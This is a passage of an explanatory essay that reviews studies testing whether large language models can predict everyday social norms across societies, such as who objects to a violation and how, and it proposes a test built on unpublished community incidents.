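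The researchers ran these four models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in July and August 2023, so the models are now very old. The researchers predicted that newer models would have the same problems if developers kept training them in the same way. More recent tests support the prediction about uniformity, but researchers still need to check whether current models also sound like outsiders.

### Norms in ninety societies

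In September 2026, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling published the largest test outside the United States, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). In that survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The models had to estimate the average rating of each scenario in each society. The researchers first tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5, then GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026.

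A model can misrepresent the differences between societies in two ways, which an invented example makes clear.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Right order, but differences too small | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Differences the right size, but wrong order | +1 | −1 | 0 |

All four models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey averages did. The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given act. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey at between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match, or between 0.26 and 0.40 after correcting for noise in the data. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation.

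This is compatible with the good results for the United States. People in most places probably find it more acceptable to laugh at a party than at a funeral. A model that gave the same answers for every country would therefore look fairly accurate in each one, even though it would miss every difference between them. An outsider most needs to know those differences, because she can guess the rest from what is acceptable at home.

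The models predicted judgements of kissing and flirting better than judgements of talking or reading a newspaper. More generally, they did better on acts that objectors would call vulgar. The researchers suggest that writers discuss differences over such acts more openly. If so, models are weakest on the ordinary details that Malinowski thought no informant would mention.

Asking in the local language helped a little. But respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers in either Arabic or English. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second, though these answers were not especially close to what Americans had said.

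About 70 per cent of the people surveyed in a typical society were students, so the averages may not represent whole countries. But students and the full samples gave almost identical averages, and asking GPT-5 about students in particular hardly improved its estimates. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered without working through the question first, and might have done better if they had. The researchers used newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, to help prepare the paper but did not test them on the scenarios.

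A test is also unreliable if its answer key is wrong. In *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know*, Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, 512 versions of eight short exchanges between people from the United States, Mexico, India and Germany. It flagged only 36 per cent of the exchanges that the researchers counted as violations of a cultural norm, and none of those between an Indian and a Mexican. But the researchers had based the exchanges on a theory that scores whole nations on their attitudes to hierarchy and uncertainty. In one supposed violation, a person is nervous about presenting an idea and a colleague says, "You shouldn't be so worried about it." The researchers did not ask Indians or Mexicans whether they would mind the remarks, so the model may have been right not to flag them.

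### Who may object?

Participants also know who may object when someone breaks a norm, and how. If James wears his brother's underwear, his brother can complain in a way that a stranger at the gym cannot. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected 450 such scenarios, including one about James, and asked 871 Americans how the person's family and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would react.

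The participants expected family and close friends to confront the person in 35 per cent of their answers, but strangers in only 8 per cent. The share who expected people to do nothing rose from 22 per cent for family and close friends to 60 per cent for strangers. The researchers gave the same questions to six models, the strongest being GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models overpredicted gossip and confrontation, and their predictions were least accurate for strangers. When the question changed from what people would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while the participants still preferred restraint.

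The models also left out much of the shame and guilt that people feel about someone else's behaviour. The participants mentioned these feelings in about 19 per cent of their answers about family and close friends, compared with 4 to 11 per cent for the models. A mother whose son insults a guest may be angry with him, but she may also be ashamed and apologise for him. A model that predicts only her anger misses that she feels implicated in what he did.

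The raters were Americans saying how they expected people to react, and nobody observed actual reactions. The researchers note that people tend to overestimate how much others will punish. If these raters did so, the models' predictions are even further from how people actually react. Some scenarios had only three raters, so their individual results are unreliable. The models' overall tendency to predict too much punishment makes sense, though, because people who let an offence pass seldom write about it. A user who asks a model how her friends will react to something she has done may end up expecting more anger than she will meet.

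### A test with unpublished cases

Most of these studies describe an act in a few words, but a fieldworker's hardest cases are longer and depend on who the people are. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such cases with 3,023 dilemmas that listeners sent to a Danish radio programme, where a panel of usually three guests discussed what to do. In one dilemma, a woman's partner keeps seeing his former girlfriend and mentions it only when the woman asks.

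The researchers listed the actions that the panel and each model recommended or advised against, and measured how closely each model agreed with the panel. A small model from the French company Mistral agreed with the panel more than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash did. Because the programmes existed mostly as sound recordings, the models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. But the guests, some of them celebrities, were speaking in public and may have avoided saying what they thought. One of the tested models also decided which recommendations matched.

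A more informative test would use cases that nobody has broadcast or published. Members of a village or congregation could describe sixty recent incidents that caused comment, such as a nephew leaving a wedding before his uncle's speech. Twenty other members would say separately whether the nephew was disrespectful, why, and how they expected the others' opinions to split. A model, another member, and an outsider who had read about the community but never lived there would answer the same questions.

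Members who did not know who had written each answer would then judge whether it could have come from one of them, as in the Imitation Game. An editor would first have to even out the style, since a model's prose might reveal which answers it wrote. The judges should also mark the reasons separately from the verdicts, because a model might reach the right verdict for a reason that no member would recognise.

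The test should include cases that members disagree about. If eleven of the twenty think the nephew was disrespectful and nine do not, the best answer is that the community is divided.

Researchers should also change one detail of the case at a time, as a linguist changes one sound in a word, and ask members to judge each new version. In one version, the nephew might have left because his child was ill. In another, his uncle might have stayed away from his father's funeral. A model that has learned only what people usually say about leaving weddings early will tend to repeat its first judgement when the members change theirs.

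A model might fail only because it had no information about the funeral, and any human visitor would have the same trouble. To separate missing facts from missing understanding, the researchers could let everyone ask a member of the group ten questions before answering. The questions would also be evidence of understanding, since someone who asks whether the uncle came to the funeral already has some idea of what respect involves there.

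If a model matched the members' judgements on the agreed, divided and altered cases, that would be strong evidence that it could judge behaviour in that community. If it did well only on the agreed cases, the result would add little to the existing studies. Sixty cases would be enough to detect only large differences, since a score of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The researchers could not publish the incidents, because later models might train on them and the people involved might object. Anyone who doubted the result would therefore have to collect sixty incidents in another village.
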